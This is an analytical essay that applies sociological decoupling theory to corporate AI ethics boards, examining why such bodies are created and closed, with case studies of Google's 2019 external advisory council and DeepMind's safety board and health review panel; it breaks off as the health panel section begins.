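# Decoupling theory and the closing of corporate AI ethics boards

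## What decoupling is, and why a ceremonial body might be closed

Decoupling is a term from the sociology of organisations for a gap between an organisation's formal structure (its offices, committees, titles and written policies) and what the organisation does or achieves. A company can have a safety committee, a code of conduct and a vice-president for ethics, and still work much as it would without them. Meyer and Rowan (1977) set out the idea in *Institutionalized Organizations*, with many examples from schools and hospitals, and researchers have since applied it to most kinds of organisation.

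Google, the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, the police-equipment maker Axon, Twitter, Microsoft, Meta and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic have all had oversight bodies of this sort. These are boards, councils, panels, trusts or teams whose stated task is to check a company's AI work. Some survive, while others lost their influence or closed. Here, a body has influence only if a documented company decision came out differently because of it, so good attendance and thoughtful reports are not enough.

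Decoupling explains fairly well why a company might create an oversight body and then largely ignore it, but it is harder to explain why the company would later close it.

### Meyer and Rowan's argument

Before 1977 most sociologists explained formal structure by its efficiency. On this view, which goes back to Max Weber, large and complicated work needs coordination, and organisations with rules and departments to supply it outcompete those without. Meyer and Rowan started from field research, which kept finding that people broke the rules, managers left decisions unimplemented, and inspection was often too vague to coordinate anything. If formal structure does not control the work, something other than control must explain why organisations have so much of it.

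Meyer and Rowan use the term "institutional myth" for a widely shared belief that a proper organisation has a certain structure, whether or not the structure works. They call it a myth because people take it for granted without checking the results, though it may be true. People who hold such a belief treat a social purpose as a technical problem with a correct, impersonal solution. No single organisation can opt out, because public opinion, professional training, the law and the courts' idea of negligence all reinforce the belief. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, a company needs No Smoking signs and a safety department to avoid charges of negligence, even if nobody enforces the signs. In another, a company benefits from employing economists. Perhaps no one reads or believes their analyses, but when a plan fails, the managers can show investors that they followed a prudent procedure.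 An ethics review could serve an AI company in the same way.

The organisation gains legitimacy, which is acceptance by regulators, staff, customers and the public that it is run as it should be. Banks lend more readily to an organisation seen as legitimate, its employees commit themselves, and government agencies ask fewer questions. Meyer and Rowan therefore proposed that organisations improve their chances of survival by building socially approved elements into their formal structure, regardless of how efficiently they work. Organisations that leave these elements out can be accused of being negligent or irrational.

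Conflict arises when the approved structure is applied to the technical core, the work that produces what the organisation sells. For the companies here, that work is building and releasing AI products. Ceremonial rules require certain kinds of activity regardless of their effects. A bus company must serve its required routes whether or not anyone is waiting, and a sick worker must see a doctor, with less concern for whether the treatment works. In terms of efficiency, these activities are pure cost. The rules are also general, while the work is full of particular cases, so a safety inspector who follows the rule may delay a job intolerably. A release review written for every product would cause the same friction for a team with a launch date. The myths also contradict one another, because different outsiders want different things.

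Meyer and Rowan considered four solutions and found each only partial. The organisation can refuse the ceremony and lose support. It can conform rigidly and cut itself off from outsiders, who will soon notice that it cannot deal with them. It can admit that the structure does not suit the work, which destroys the legitimacy the structure was meant to provide. Or it can promise reform, which implies that the present structure is improper.

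Decoupling avoids these problems by keeping the organisation's formal structure while letting the work proceed independently of it. Managers keep goals vague, or define them by activities rather than results. Hospitals aim to treat patients rather than cure them, and schools aim to produce students rather than learning. Data on results become scarce. A board told to "advise on responsible innovation" can likewise hardly fail at it. Managers also avoid inspection or turn it into a ritual, because comparing the structure closely with the work would create a public record of the inconsistencies. They delegate tasks to professionals and don't supervise them.

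An assumption of good faith makes decoupling tolerable. People inside the organisation presume that their colleagues are doing their jobs, and tactfully overlook signs that they aren't. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments also tend to accept credentials and broad goals at face value, partly because checking them would be more troublesome and less certain.

Organisations differ in how prone they are to decoupling. Meyer and Rowan placed them on a continuum. At one end are organisations whose output buyers can easily judge, and whose success depends on efficiency. At the other are organisations such as schools and government bureaucracies, whose output is hard to appraise and which depend on people's confidence in them. An AI company seems to belong at both ends. A customer can find out in an afternoon whether a model writes working code, but hardly anyone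 outside the company can tell whether an ethics review made the model safer. One would therefore expect such a company to manage its product tightly and to tie its oversight only loosely to the product.

The 1977 article is a work of theory, with illustrations and a list of proposed studies, some of which have since been done. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) reviews the literature and describes several cases, including one at Swedish Rail. Managers there carried out a radical reform and expected near chaos, but were surprised to find that the trains and the operational supervisors had carried on almost undisturbed. Cases like this show that decoupling happens, but statistical studies are needed to establish how common it is and when to expect it.

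### Why companies end up with similar bodies

Meyer and Rowan explained why an organisation wants an approved structure. Six years later, in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000), DiMaggio and Powell addressed how so many organisations come to want the same one. They described three pressures that make organisations in one field grow alike.

Coercive pressure comes from those with power over the organisation, typically the state, but also a funder or large customer that makes a practice a condition of doing business. Mimetic (imitative) pressure comes from uncertainty, because managers who do not know what will work copy peers who look successful. Normative pressure comes from the professions, because people with the same training carry the same idea of proper practice from one employer to the next.

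All three can act on one organisation. *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) retells the example of WNET, a New York public television station that DiMaggio and Powell had observed first-hand. The Reagan administration had cut the station's federal funding, and WNET had reason not to upset its critics in Washington. Staff moving between employers and the habit of copying competitors in uncertain times also encouraged it to conform. Consultants then recommended replacing its many small autonomous departments with a more top-down organisation, and WNET came to look like other broadcasters.

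In AI oversight, coercive pressure might come from a government buyer who asks who reviews the product, imitative pressure from a rival that announces an ethics board, and professional pressure from newly hired researchers who expect a review process. The distinction also matters for closure, since these pressures would fade in different ways. Coercive pressure ends when the law changes or the customer stops asking. Imitation can lead companies to close their boards once a prominent company has dropped its own and suffered no harm. Professional pressure may end when the researchers who expected a review process leave.

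Boxenbaum and Jonsson complain that even after three decades it is hard to tell how well the evidence supports this theory, because researchers never agreed on in what respect organisations should become alike or how to measure it. Similar names on an organisation chart are also weak evidence of similar practice. Meyer and Rowan themselves expected organisations in the same industry to look alike on paper but differ a good deal in what they did.

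### Two kinds of gap

In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) distinguished two forms of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, a rule or body exists but nobody uses it. In means–ends decoupling, people use it but it fails to serve its stated purpose. They argued that means–ends decoupling is the more common and more consequential form, and that researchers had missed it because they had long considered only whether an organisation carried out its policy.

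As an example of policy–practice decoupling, suppose a company announces that a review panel must approve every new model before release. The panel has a charter, a chair and a page on the company's website. But product managers, under pressure to ship, classify each new model as an update to an old one. Updates don't need approval, so the panel receives nothing to review.

Suppose a second company sends every model to its panel. The panel meets weekly, reads a forty-question form on fairness and returns the form if any answer is missing. Teams take the review seriously, and some launches are delayed by a week. But the questions concern paperwork, such as whether the team has listed its data sources, and nobody measures how the released model treats the people who use it. This is an example of means–ends decoupling because the company follows its policy fully, but the model may be no fairer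 as a result. An auditor who checked only for compliance would find nothing wrong.

Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, add that a policy can go unused for lack of capacity as well as lack of will. Some of the American charities they studied did not have the skills to carry out the management techniques they had adopted. The paper also draws on Michael Power's work on auditing, in which organisations create audit committees and audit officers to deal with auditors. The audits really take place, but inside a sub-unit whose work has little to do with the organisation's purpose. A busy oversight team could easily become just as separate from its company's main work.

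According to Bromley and Powell, means–ends decoupling has consequences of its own. When nobody can tell whether an activity produces the desired result, organisations monitor it more and more. Their internal structure grows more complex, they reform themselves perpetually, and they divert resources from their main goals. A company that keeps replacing one ethics structure with another may be learning from its mistakes, or it may be reforming perpetually because, like other organisations in this position, it cannot measure success.

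The distinction is still in use. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) applies it to corporate social responsibility and argues for moving on from whether companies carry out such activities to what the activities do for society and the environment. For AI oversight, the second question is much harder to answer. Minutes and interviews can establish whether a panel reviewed a product, but judging whether the review made the product less harmful requires some idea of what would have happened without it, which outsiders seldom have.

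### Bad faith and ethics washing

Decoupling need not be deception. Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence ceremony generates is "in no way fraudulent". They had in mind staff who believe in the structure and work hard behind the scenes to keep things running. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe the original idea as a conscious disconnect, and they note that an organisation practising it has to avoid close inspection or face exposure as a fraud. These descriptions are compatible, because staff can work sincerely to maintain a structure that looks like a fraud to an outsider who discovers how little it does.

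There is also direct evidence that gaps between policy and practice can open without a plan. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. It compared firms, in groups of two or three from the same industry and region, that had put social-responsibility policies into practice to different degrees, so outside pressure alone could not explain the difference. Where firms responded locally, without coordination across the company, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes emergent, meaning it resulted from many small, uncoordinated choices. A large AI company with dozens of product teams and one small ethics group could easily develop an emergent gap.

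Outsiders are not always deceived, either. In *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024) question the standard assumption that policymakers who demand a practice really want it carried out. Some may silently expect a ceremonial response and be content with it. If so, a board that does nothing can satisfy everyone involved as long as nobody draws attention to it.

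Ethics washing overlaps with decoupling but is a different idea. It means signalling a commitment to ethics without acting in line with it, and the term is ordinarily an accusation. It compares a company's public message with its conduct, whereas decoupling compares formal structure with practice or results and leaves motive open. A company that publishes a set of principles and ignores them is ethics washing even if it has no formal structure. A company can also have a decoupled body without ethics washing, such as an internal review team that it never advertised and that product managers quietly bypass. The second company in the example above, with its diligent panel and useless form, is also decoupled, but calling it ethics washing would require showing at least that the company misrepresented the form to the public.

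### The puzzle of closure

On this account, a ceremonial oversight body gives a company legitimacy for the cost of a few salaries or fees, and it leaves the technical core alone. Once the body exists, closing it saves little and invites the charge of negligence that it was set up to prevent. The theory therefore predicts that such bodies will remain in place but idle.

Meyer and Rowan claimed that an organisation that conforms to expectations, such as a school, outlives one that does not. They did not make this claim about the committees inside organisations, and it extends to a committee only if outsiders continue to expect one. In *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, Tolbert and Zucker (1994) raised two further doubts. First, researchers had assumed, without evidence, that symbolic structures require few resources relative to the benefits they bring. Second, researchers had left an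 "unanswered riddle" about how a structure can go on signalling commitment once it is widely known to have no effect on what people do.

Tolbert and Zucker proposed treating institutionalisation as a matter of degree. A new structure begins as one organisation's response to its own problem, and at first it may last only as long as the person who holds the post. If advocates can persuade others that the structure solves a general problem, it spreads. Many structures get no further than this, and they often prove to be fads. Their examples included quality circles, small groups of workers who met to improve production. Only a few structures become fixtures, like tenure at American universities or drinks on aeroplanes, and removing one probably takes a major change in its surroundings.

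Corporate AI oversight has probably not passed the middle stage. Its forms still differ widely, from outside advisory councils to trusts with legal powers, and Tolbert and Zucker expected variety to shrink as a structure becomes established. This makes closures less surprising, since organisations readily abandon half-established structures for newer and more promising ones. It does not explain why one body closed in a particular month while another carried on. There are at least five possible explanations for that.

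### Five explanations, and how to tell them apart

**The outside pressure faded.** A body that exists to satisfy outsiders loses its purpose when they stop paying attention. If this happened, press coverage, staff protest, regulators' interest or customers' questions should have declined before the closure. Several companies facing the same decline in pressure should have closed bodies of different kinds at about the same time, with little outcry. The bodies that survive should be those that a law, a contract or a persistent customer still requires. Researchers have to measure the pressure separately from the closure, because otherwise they could treat any closure as proof that the pressure had gone.

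**A body might be closed because it took its task seriously and became a burden to the company.** Sociologists call it recoupling when a ceremonial structure begins to affect daily work. This could happen because a company that wants a credible board will recruit people with professional standards and reputations to protect. Such a board delays products and writes unwelcome reports. Boxenbaum and Jonsson mention a case study by Catherine Turco in which employees refused to go along with decoupling when it took them too far from their professional role. A documented dispute shortly before the closure, for example over a release or a publication, would be good evidence for this explanation. Stronger evidence would be a company that closed its active body and kept its idle ones. The explanation can't apply to a body that never reviewed anything.

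**The body itself drew criticism.** Boxenbaum and Jonsson point out that outsiders may detect decoupling, and that a structure they have exposed is likely to bring shame instead of legitimacy. Critics can also object to a body for other reasons, such as who sits on it, and this too can harm the company's legitimacy. Evidence for this explanation would be a closure within days or weeks of a public row about the body rather than a product, perhaps before the body had made a single decision. The timing helps to distinguish this explanation from the first, in which the body closes while attention is falling rather than rising.

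**A reorganisation or a change of owner moved the work that the body oversaw.** When a company merges, changes chief executive or cuts staff, an oversight body can disappear along with its division or the executive who sponsored it. That would fit Tolbert and Zucker's observation about young structures that depend on one office-holder. If this explanation is right, the closure should coincide with the wider change, and the oversight staff should have been cut about as heavily as nearby teams. If a company cut a tenth of its engineers and the whole of its ethics team, the reorganisation explains when the team closed, but not why the company chose that team.

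**Ordinary teams absorbed the body's task.** Companies often call this an improvement, arguing that ethics should be everyone's job and belongs close to the product. They may sometimes be right, since reviewers spread across product teams could affect daily work more than a remote committee did. But the change also makes oversight harder to see, because there are no minutes to request and no members who could resign in public. This is the protection from inspection that Meyer and Rowan described. Before accepting that the move is an improvement, a reader would want to know who now holds the old body's powers and with what budget, and to see at least one decision that has come out differently since. If a company can name the new reporting line but no such decision, it has shown only that it has a new formal structure.

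More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A company may use a round of cost-cutting to close a team that had annoyed product managers, at a time when few outsiders would object. In that case, the most useful comparison is with a body that survived the same upheaval. Testimony also needs some discounting, because executives have reason to prefer the fourth and fifth explanations and former members of a closed body have reason to prefer the second. A statement is most credible when it goes against the speaker's interest.

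## Google's external AI council, 2019

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) on 26 March 2019 and dissolved it on 4 April, before its eight members had met. The council never reviewed anything, so it cannot have become a burden to Google's product teams. Outsiders were still paying attention, and they objected to the council itself, but mostly to one of the people Google had invited.

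### Project Maven and the AI Principles

Pressure for oversight began inside Google, which had been supplying the US military with AI to analyse drone footage under a Pentagon programme called Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work, and the dispute led to a series of resignations, according to Kelly's *Google Reveals AI & Emerging Technology Ethics Panel*. Google decided not to renew the contract (Fortune, 2019), and in June 2018 it published its AI Principles, which set out how it would develop and use the technology. They included a pledge not to build AI for weapons, which Google dropped in 2025.

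The petitioners changed Google's decision about a military contract without holding any oversight post, whereas the council never changed a company decision.

Google first set up three internal review groups to apply the principles, according to 9to5Google. One handled daily operations and initial assessments, while the other two supplied expertise and took the hardest cases. Google had also declined to sell a facial recognition service until it had settled the policy questions. It then added the external council to avoid another backlash like the one over Maven, according to IT Pro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week*. IT Pro expected the council to intervene if a similar controversy arose, though Google had given it no means of doing so.

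### Eight members, four meetings

Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, announced the council at a technology conference in San Francisco and in a blog post, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). Walker wrote that it would consider hard questions arising under Google's AI Principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, and provide "diverse perspectives to inform our work". Members would serve through 2019 and meet four times, starting in April.

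Five of the eight were academics: the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti, the mathematician Bubacarr Bah, the language-technology researcher De Kai, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. William Burns was a former US deputy secretary of state, and Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Dyan Gibbens ran Trumbull, a company that worked on automation and drones for the energy and defence industries. Google (2019) wrote that she had managed engineering and logistics for Global Hawk, a military surveillance drone.

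The council had few written powers. Walker's post gave members no right to see a product before release, obtain documents or receive a reply to their advice. VentureBeat noted that the group did not appear to have any binding power. Bryson agreed but did not consider this a defect. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (2019), a blog post from shortly after the closure, she wrote that Google had never meant the council to have executive control, and that it was an advisory council, not an ethics board.

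Members were unpaid. They could share general lessons from the discussions in their own work, and Google planned to publish its own summary report, which The Japan Times (2019) said was due at the end of the year. But Walker did not promise that the report would list the members' recommendations or show which ones Google had accepted. Google could also close the council at any time, and it announced the closure in a short note at the top of Walker's original post.

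### From announcement to closure

Gibbens's appointment reopened the argument over Maven, but James's caused far more anger. The Heritage Foundation opposed regulating carbon emissions, took a hard line on immigration and had argued against legal protections for LGBTQ people. In MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019), an anonymous employee who helped to draft the protest letter argued that when AI fails, it fails for the same groups that Heritage's policies would already harm. Some systems, for instance, had misidentified transgender people.

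Acquisti withdrew on 30 March, writing on Twitter that the council was not "the right forum for me to engage in this important work". He did not mention James. News outlets disagreed about whether he had resigned or, as Time put it, declined the invitation, but Google had already listed him as a member. His departure was the first public blow to the council's credibility.

Staff published their petition, "Googlers Against Transphobia and Hate", on 1 April to demand James's removal. By 5:30 p.m. Eastern time that day, 855 Google employees and 143 other people had signed it. The organisers claimed over 2,300 employees and 300 outside supporters on the day the council closed, while the copy held by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019), is attributed to 2,476 Googlers. The signatories argued that, in its approach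 to ethics, Google put closeness to power above the wellbeing of trans people, other LGBTQ people and immigrants. They wanted representatives of vulnerable communities at the centre of decisions about ethics.

The remaining members now had to defend being on the council. Floridi had not known who the other panellists would be, according to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council amid complaints* (2019). He called the invitation to James a "grave error" in a statement quoted in Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019), and said he had recommended that Google remove her. But he stayed, reasoning that he should try to make a difference before resigning. Bryson stayed too. Asked whether she was comfortable serving with James, she replied that she knew worse about one of the other members.

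On 4 April Google announced that it was ending the whole council, although the petitioners had asked it to remove only one member. It said that "in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted", and that it would start again and find different ways of getting outside opinions.

### Was the council a ceremony?

There is a good case that the council was badly designed, whoever sat on it. In Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, the reporter Kelsey Piper called a seat on the council an "unpaid, toothless position". She argued that nobody could understand everything Google was doing with AI in four meetings, let alone give detailed guidance on it. On this view, removing Kay Coles James would not have fixed the council. Several of the experts quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* agreed. Sam Gregory of the human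 rights group Witness said that such a group needs authority to refuse projects. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, doubted that four meetings a year could affect products developed so quickly.

The council's weak design does not show what Google wanted from it, but there is some circumstantial evidence that Google wanted goodwill in Washington. MIT Technology Review suggested that Google may have chosen James and Gibbens to appease its right-wing critics, and noted that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met President Trump around the time of the announcement. Trump said afterwards that they had discussed Google's commitment to the US military and "political fairness".

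James's account fits this suggestion surprisingly well, although she wrote it to defend the council. In *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, James (2019) wrote that her organisation worried that Google suppressed conservative voices in its search results, and that she took the invitation as a reassuring sign that the company meant to treat a range of viewpoints fairly. After the closure, she asked how Google could expect conservatives to defend it against hostile policies from the left. This is close to what Meyer and Rowan meant by legitimacy. An important outside group became less suspicious because of who was on the committee, before the committee had done any work, and withdrew its goodwill when the committee was closed. Her account doesn't prove that Google planned to exchange a seat on the council for that goodwill.

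Bryson's account is the best evidence that Google did want the council's advice. At the first meeting, she wrote, Google expected the members to "stress test" a facial recognition policy that it had drafted internally. This would have taken a whole day, at least a quarter of all the time Google wanted from them. Google was holding back a facial recognition service until it had such a policy, so the members would have been advising on a pending commercial decision. Google had no need to bring them an unfinished policy if it wanted only a list of distinguished names.

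She also reported that Google said it had looked for members who knew things its own staff did not, came from varied backgrounds, and would speak bluntly but could also listen and change their minds. By those criteria, James's appointment was a deliberate attempt to bring disagreement to the council. James said she had looked forward to testing her thinking against members who might disagree with her.

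Bryson's description of the planned agenda is specific, and there seems little reason to doubt it. She questioned people at Google after the council had collapsed, when they had an obvious reason to describe it as a serious project, and she had some reason to believe them because she had joined the council and defended it. But she was not protecting the company. DIGIT reported that she had told the Telegraph she did not understand the lack of transparency over the council. After the closure she complained that Google had "pulled the plug rather than defend themselves", in remarks that Business Insider repeated.

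Her claim that the public would be less safe without the council is harder to accept. The members might have found a serious flaw in the policy and Google might have corrected it, or Google might have left the policy unchanged. Outsiders would have had trouble telling which had happened, because Google had not committed to publishing the council's advice or answering it. Piper proposed a board that would make specific recommendations in public, with Google obliged to say whether it had followed them and why, so that outsiders could see whether the board had any influence.

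The two readings are therefore less opposed than they look. The employees who planned the first meeting probably wanted criticism of the facial recognition policy, and the executives who approved the list of members may also have wanted to please Washington. The council had no influence on any Google product, but it is a poor example of decoupling. Google closed it a few weeks before it was due to start work, so nobody can say whether Google would have used it.

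Critics of the council still tended to call it ethics washing. Meredith Whittaker, a Google employee and AI researcher who campaigned against it, welcomed the closure as a victory over "ethics-washing that makes room for bigotry", in a statement quoted by Common Dreams (2019). That charge combines two complaints with different remedies. Google could have addressed the complaint about bigotry by replacing James and keeping the council's design. This would not have addressed the complaint about ethics washing, because the council would still have lacked power, and more acceptable members might have made the problem worse by attracting less scrutiny.

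### A loud closure, and no new council

Of the five possible explanations for a closure, the one that fits here is that the body itself drew criticism. Google closed the council three days after the petition appeared, while people were still signing it. It never explained why it did not simply drop James, as the petitioners and Floridi wanted. One plausible reason is that it faced two audiences with contradictory demands, which Meyer and Rowan regarded as a normal hazard of formal structure. Keeping James would have prolonged the staff revolt, and removing her alone would have looked to conservatives like a purge. Closing the council avoided that choice and was easy to do, since there were no salaries to pay off and no work in progress.

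Closing the council did not end the criticism of Google. In her Washington Post article a week later, James accused the company of giving in to a "rage mob". In July, Senator Ted Cruz questioned a Google vice-president about the closure at a Senate hearing (del Guidice, 2019, *Ted Cruz Presses Executive on Why Google Disbanded Panel*). Whittaker said that after the council closed, Google told her that her role would change dramatically and that she would have to give up her work at the AI Now Institute, a research centre. The Verge reported her allegation that this was retaliation for organising staff protests, including a mass walkout in 2018.

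Google named no replacement when it closed the council. Its promise to find "different ways" of hearing from outsiders committed it to very little, because Walker's original post had already said the company would keep gathering feedback from partners and organisations around the world. The internal review groups continued as before. The headline of The Star's *The Google AI ethics board with actual power is still around* (2019) contrasted the council with an internal board that could affect decisions and was unaffected by the dispute.

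The closure probably changed little about who decided what at Google, but it removed the only part of the arrangement whose members were free to criticise the company in public, as Floridi and Bryson had both done within days of their appointment. Bryson presumed that Google still had its facial recognition policy, without the outside test that the council was supposed to provide.

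## Two boards at DeepMind: the safety board and the health review panel

Google's external council closed before it could meet. By then DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, had tried two oversight bodies of its own. The first was a safety board that Google accepted as a condition of the purchase. Its membership was secret and it met once. The second was a panel of outsiders who reviewed DeepMind's work with British hospitals. They had a budget, published two reports and could speak freely to the press. The panel closed when DeepMind handed its hospital app to Google.

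### A promise made in a sale

DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, hoped to build artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most mental work. They worried about what an owner might do with it, and in 2014 they were able to set terms. Google agreed to create a safety board (also called an ethics board) and to limit how DeepMind's technology could be used. According to Hassabis, the agreement ruled out using any of it for "military or intelligence purposes". Alex Turner, a research scientist who later left DeepMind over this question, quotes the statement in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026).

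News of the board got out at the time of the sale, but the companies did not publish its membership. Three years later, Alex Hern of the Guardian asked in a headline what had happened to it. Hodson (2019) gave the fullest account of its written powers in *DeepMind and Google*, an article for The Economist's magazine 1843. Hodson's sources described an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement that would give the board control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built. If they were right, the board was far stronger on paper than Google's external council. But its main power concerned a technology that did not yet exist, and it had no known authority over what DeepMind was building in the meantime.

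The board met in August 2015 at the California headquarters of SpaceX, the rocket company run by Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind before the sale. *Ego, Fear and Money*, a New York Times article by Metz and colleagues (2023), reconstructs the meeting. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, attended with its chairman, Eric Schmidt. Suleyman warned them that AI could spread disinformation and destroy jobs, and that the public would blame Google. Schmidt and Page thought his worries were overblown.

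Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes this as the board's first and only meeting. Musk reportedly left believing that Google would accept no limit on its power. That is a rival's opinion, since he helped found OpenAI four months later. Founding OpenAI would have made it awkward for him to stay on DeepMind's board in any case. His departure might explain why the board needed a new member, but it doesn't explain why the board never met again.

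This is a very plain case of policy–practice decoupling, because the board existed in an agreement and nobody used it. Unlike the formal structures that Meyer and Rowan describe, which organisations display to win outsiders' confidence, this board was almost unknown to outsiders. It had to satisfy the sellers, who could walk away before the sale but worked for Google afterwards. Nobody outside knew enough about the board to complain when it stopped meeting. No budget, minutes or report has come to light, nor has any company decision that the board changed.

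### Project Mario

DeepMind's leaders then tried to obtain a separate legal structure for the whole laboratory, an effort called Project Mario. Olson (2021) reported on the talks in the Wall Street Journal article *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. The founders had considered, among other ideas, a legal form that nonprofit groups use. They reasoned that a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Unlike the safety board, such a structure would have given them a legal position that Google could not simply neglect.

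The talks went on for years. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks were over and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. According to Olson's sources, the separation made little financial sense for Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had paid for DeepMind and was still funding it. This is plausible, since DeepMind was asking its owner to keep paying for the research while giving up some control over the results.

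Hassabis later gave a more personal explanation to his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, author of *The Infinity Machine* (2026). In remarks that Turner quotes, Hassabis said he had at first wanted a "trustless" way to ensure safety, one that would not depend on anyone's good intentions. He later decided to focus on building real trust with Google's leaders, so that he would have a say when a safety question came up.

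Both explanations may be true. An executive whom the chief executive trusts can sometimes stop a project with a phone call, which no outside board can do. But Hassabis settled for trust after failing to get the legal structure, so he has a reason to think well of it. Outsiders also cannot easily check the arrangement, because there may be no record if Hassabis talked Google out of something dangerous in a private meeting.

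### The limits on military use

From 2018, a staff pledge and Google's AI Principles added to the sale agreement's limit on military work. According to Turner, Hassabis, the senior Google engineer Jeff Dean and other staff pledged that year to have no part in building, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. The AI Principles, which followed the staff revolt over Project Maven, ruled out AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

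Google removed both prohibitions on 4 February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, another senior Google executive, announced the change in a joint post. They argued that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies ought to lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. In the new principles, Google promised appropriate human oversight, due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

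Someone who thinks democratic governments need good AI for their defence could reasonably prefer the new wording, since the old rule might have kept Google out of defensible projects as well as bad ones. But the new wording is much harder to break, because Google can describe its oversight of almost any contract as appropriate. Under the old rule, an outsider could have shown a breach by finding a weapons contract. Meyer and Rowan noticed the same habit of defining goals by activities rather than results in other organisations.

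Hassabis said in an interview after the update that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner objected on an internal channel that this was inconsistent with the announcement, and many colleagues said they were disappointed.

The new principles were tested early in 2026, when the Pentagon asked AI companies to supply their models for all lawful uses. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products within six months, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic challenged the label in court. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted terms similar to those Google later signed.

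Turner tried to stop Google from signing. In the longer essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he describes writing a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms and sending it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Some fairly junior employees looked at it first, and Turner never heard back from the senior ones. He also had lunch with Dean, by now Google's chief scientist, hoping Dean would threaten to resign. Meanwhile, Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported on 27 April that hundreds of Google's AI researchers had signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work.

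Google signed its deal at about the same time. Turner learned of it from a group chat shortly before midnight. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) reports that the terms let the Pentagon use Google's Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Under the contract, humans must oversee any use of the models in autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but Google has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions.

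As reported, the contract names two uses that need human oversight, but gives Google no veto if it disagrees with the government about whether a particular use is lawful. If those terms are accurate, Turner's description of the deal as having no restrictions on either use is too strong. His narrower complaint, that Google won no binding safeguards, is easier to defend. He also wrote at the time that Google had committed to modifying its safety filters at the government's request.

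Google told Business Insider that the agreement was an amendment to an existing contract, which would make it less of a turning point than its critics suggest. Google also says it applies oversight to its public-sector work, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). On 1 May, the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, named Google as one of eight companies with such agreements. Google could fairly add that refusing would not have left the Pentagon without AI, and that Anthropic's experience showed how refusing could harm a company. DiMaggio and Powell counted pressure from a large customer among the forces that lead organisations to adopt approved structures, but here the customer was pressing companies to give up their restrictions.

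Turner left on 9 June 2026. He had lost the argument inside the company, so he has reason to think badly of those who won it, and he tells readers that they cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations. But he also gave up a senior research job without another to go to. His belief that Dean could have stopped the deal is a guess, as he more or less admits. Dean later left to start a company, and Turner wrote in an August note to the essay that no public information connected Dean's departure with the Pentagon.

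The resignations continued in October, when Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined DeepMind to work on electricity grids, resigned over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reported that the BBC had spoken to several others who had resigned or were preparing to.

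A working safety board might not have stopped the agreement, because its reported powers covered artificial general intelligence and the ban on military use was a separate promise. But the board could have recorded an objection and perhaps obtained an answer. Turner had to rely on persuading individual executives, which is a weakness of the seat-at-the-table approach. He now argues for binding contracts, independent auditors and "review bodies that cannot be quietly dissolved".

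### A panel with a budget and a right to speak

DeepMind's other oversight body, the Independent Review Panel, was public from the start. DeepMind announced it in February 2016, together with its medical division, DeepMind Health. The division's main product was Streams, a phone app that alerted clinicians at the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, to signs of acute kidney injury. This sudden kidney damage has few early symptoms and can be fatal. Streams used a standard National Health Service (NHS) formula and no AI. The Royal Free had given DeepMind the identifiable records of 1.6 million patients in late 2015 to test the app, according to the panel's first annual report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017).

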